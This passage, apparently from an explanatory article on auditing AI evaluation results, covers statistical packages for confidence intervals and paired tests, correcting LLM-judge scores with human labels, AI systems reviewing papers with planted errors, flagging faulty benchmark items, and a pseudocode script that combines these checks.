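Per-item results let a program check the scores themselves. *The Metanym Game* (2026), a benchmark paper, includes a script that rebuilds a published accuracy table for 12 models from the raw records and stops if any number differs. A second program, written without reference to the original extraction program, also extracts the answers again. Comparing the two sets of answers turned up six questionable credits out of 198 for one model and two for another. The six credits amount to 3 percentage points, which is larger than many published gains.

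Two packages from 2026 calculate confidence intervals and run significance tests from a table with one row per item and model. One of them, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), is a Python library with Wilson intervals, clustered intervals and paired tests. One of its tests randomly swaps the two models' results on each item, repeats this many times, and counts how often the gap between their scores is at least as large as the observed gap. If swapping often produces a gap that large, the observed gap could easily be due to chance.

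The library also corrects for multiple comparisons. Comparing every pair of nine models takes 36 tests. If the models were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level would be 84%. Holm's method, one of the two that evalci offers, multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35 and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. Destefanis and colleagues found that only 28 of the 46 papers that used significance tests made a correction, although the median number of tests was 24.

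Chandrahas applied the method to nine models' published scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction:

| Higher model | Lower model | Gap | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 points | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 points | 0.065 |

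These three results are borderline, and per-item data might reverse them. Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies and so had to use an unpaired test. If the models' results were correlated at 0.5 across questions, as Miller assumed in the earlier example, a paired test would give adjusted p-values of about 0.003, and all three gaps would be significant. Chandrahas acknowledges that a paired test would probably find more of the gaps significant.

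The second package, evalstats, is for small tests and for scores from LLM judges. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran simulations to find which methods work best for each type of data and sample size, and evalstats chooses among them automatically. The package gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, and this warning applies to evalci's paired differences on such tests because evalci puts a bootstrap interval around each one.

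Arawjo's strongest warning is against running significance tests on a judge's raw scores. In the simulations, for many measures of agreement between judge and humans, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a very consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks significant. The package therefore corrects the judge with a sample of human labels. In its simplest form, the correction is:

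- corrected mean = judge's mean on all items + mean of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled items

Suppose a judge calls 30% of 1,000 responses unsafe. People label 50 of them and find 24% unsafe, while the judge had called 34% of the same 50 unsafe. The corrected rate is 30 + (24 − 34), or 20%. The correction works only if the labelled responses are a random sample and the human labels are right. The package also needs at least 15 human labels, and its intervals include the uncertainty from the small labelled sample.

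Neither package can detect from a column of scores that several items came from the same source. If the user doesn't identify the clusters, the intervals will be too narrow, as they were for the maths problems built from ten templates.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read the whole paper, including the parts that don't fit any fixed format. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems or settings:

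| System | Planted errors caught | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial service | 57 | 305 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial service | 30 | 125 |
| All 11 combined | 93 | not given |

Combining different systems helped much more than rerunning the same one. Three runs of the same model found no additional errors, while the general-purpose models together found 91. GPT-5.5 costs about 30 cents per paper, so using several models is affordable.

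All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Unlike a wrong number, which usually contradicts something else in the paper, a missing sentence may leave no inconsistency to detect.

This is a problem for safety evaluations because unreported variance is also an omission. A table can be consistent even if it leaves out error bars, the number of runs or the number of excluded items. A system given only a general request to find errors may therefore miss the kind of fault that reviews of AI papers find most often. The systems missed seven omissions in psychology papers and caught some others, which is too little evidence to estimate how often this would happen.

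A fixed list of questions should work better than a general request, although Litvak didn't test one. The reviewers in Destefanis and colleagues' audit checked every paper for particular items and found that only 32 of 83 relevant studies reported how much their results varied. A language model could do the same, for instance by quoting the sentence that gives the number of runs, and a program could then confirm that the sentence is in the paper.

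Litvak didn't measure false positives. The best system made about 51 comments per paper, and roughly seven of them matched planted errors. The rest may have been real flaws in the original papers or mistakes by the model, and someone would have to check them. The GPT-5 checker discussed earlier found 62% of the errors that Bianchi and colleagues planted in tables and figures. Its 83% precision may not apply to open-ended reviews, because it looked only for objective mistakes.

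### Faulty items and silent failures

None of the numerical checks can detect wrong labels. Suppose five of the example monitor's 19 false alarms were harmful transcripts that a reviewer had mislabelled as benign. Correcting the labels would raise precision from 61.2% to 71.4% and recall from 60.0% to 63.6%. Both sets of scores are internally consistent, so both would pass the checks.

Finding faulty questions requires results from many models. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Koyejo, Truong and colleagues at Stanford, uses statistics from educational testing theory to flag questions with unusual answer patterns, such as those that unexpectedly many models get wrong. A language model then reviews each flagged question and explains what might be wrong with it, and a person makes the final decision.

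According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), 84% of the flagged questions across nine benchmarks had demonstrable flaws. In one benchmark, the grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00" because the listed answer was "$5". After the team revised one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

The 84% is a precision, so it doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method missed. A flaw that affects all models equally could be hard to spot from their answers. The method also needs human reviewers who can recognise a bad label, which is difficult for borderline safety items that people disagree about.

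Another way to examine a benchmark is to edit its questions and see whether the scores change when they should. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) did this in *Auditing the Audit* with five safety benchmarks and two open models, and found that their own code had failed in several ways. One edit was supposed to relabel the answer options, but on BBQ and TruthfulQA (a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods), the new labels never reached the prompt that the scorer used. The scores therefore couldn't change, which would have looked like evidence that the benchmarks were robust.

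In another case, the program could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. Li and colleagues also introduced a new bug while fixing an old one, and caught it only by inspecting the raw scores. They propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could pass all six, because they hadn't yet implemented two of the checks.

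### One script that joins the checks

A checker needs a third outcome besides "pass" and "flag", for material it can't read. Bayizere learned this when a script that checked the layout of tables couldn't read one, recorded it as having no columns, and passed it. The outline below therefore reports anything unreadable as "cannot check".

```
for each row of the results table:
    if a needed number is missing or unreadable:
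        report CANNOT CHECK for the tests that need it

    for each percentage based on n items:
        if no whole number k gives it after rounding:
            FLAG "impossible percentage"

    if there are no harmful items or no benign items:
        FLAG "one class only"
    search all possible values of TP and TN
    if no pair reproduces every printed score:
        FLAG "scores disagree: check averaging and exclusions"

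    calculate accuracy, precision and F1 for each constant answer
    if the model's score is no higher than the best of these:
        FLAG "this score is no evidence of discrimination"

if per-item results are available:
    recalculate the table and FLAG any difference
    calculate intervals, clustered by source
    compare models with paired tests, then correct for all pairs

for each required fact (exclusions by class, runs per item,
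                        meaning of error bars, method of averaging):
    ask a language model to quote the sentence that states it
    if the quotation is not in the paper:
        FLAG "not stated"
```

Most of this can run in seconds. Here is what it would report for some of the cases from earlier sections:

| Case | Information needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anand's caption, with 45.8% of 92 papers | Printed table | Impossible percentage |
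| Velarde and colleagues' precision of 1.00, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.10 | Printed table | Scores disagree |
| WildGuard's F1 on SimpleSafetyTests | Class counts | One class only |
| Five models' F1 on R-Judge | Class counts | No higher than a constant answer |
| López-Ávila and colleagues' averages with missing files | Per-item results and a list of expected files | Table differs from the recalculation |
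| Anthropic's BBQ bias scores of zero | Number of questions answered | Not stated |

The R-Judge flag applies to the F1 scores, not the models, since at least one of the five models has a balanced accuracy clearly above chance. The BBQ zeros would pass every numerical test, and the script would catch them only because its list of required facts includes exclusions. Someone has to put exclusions on that list, and in Anthropic's case it took a person who knew the benchmark well to think of asking about them.
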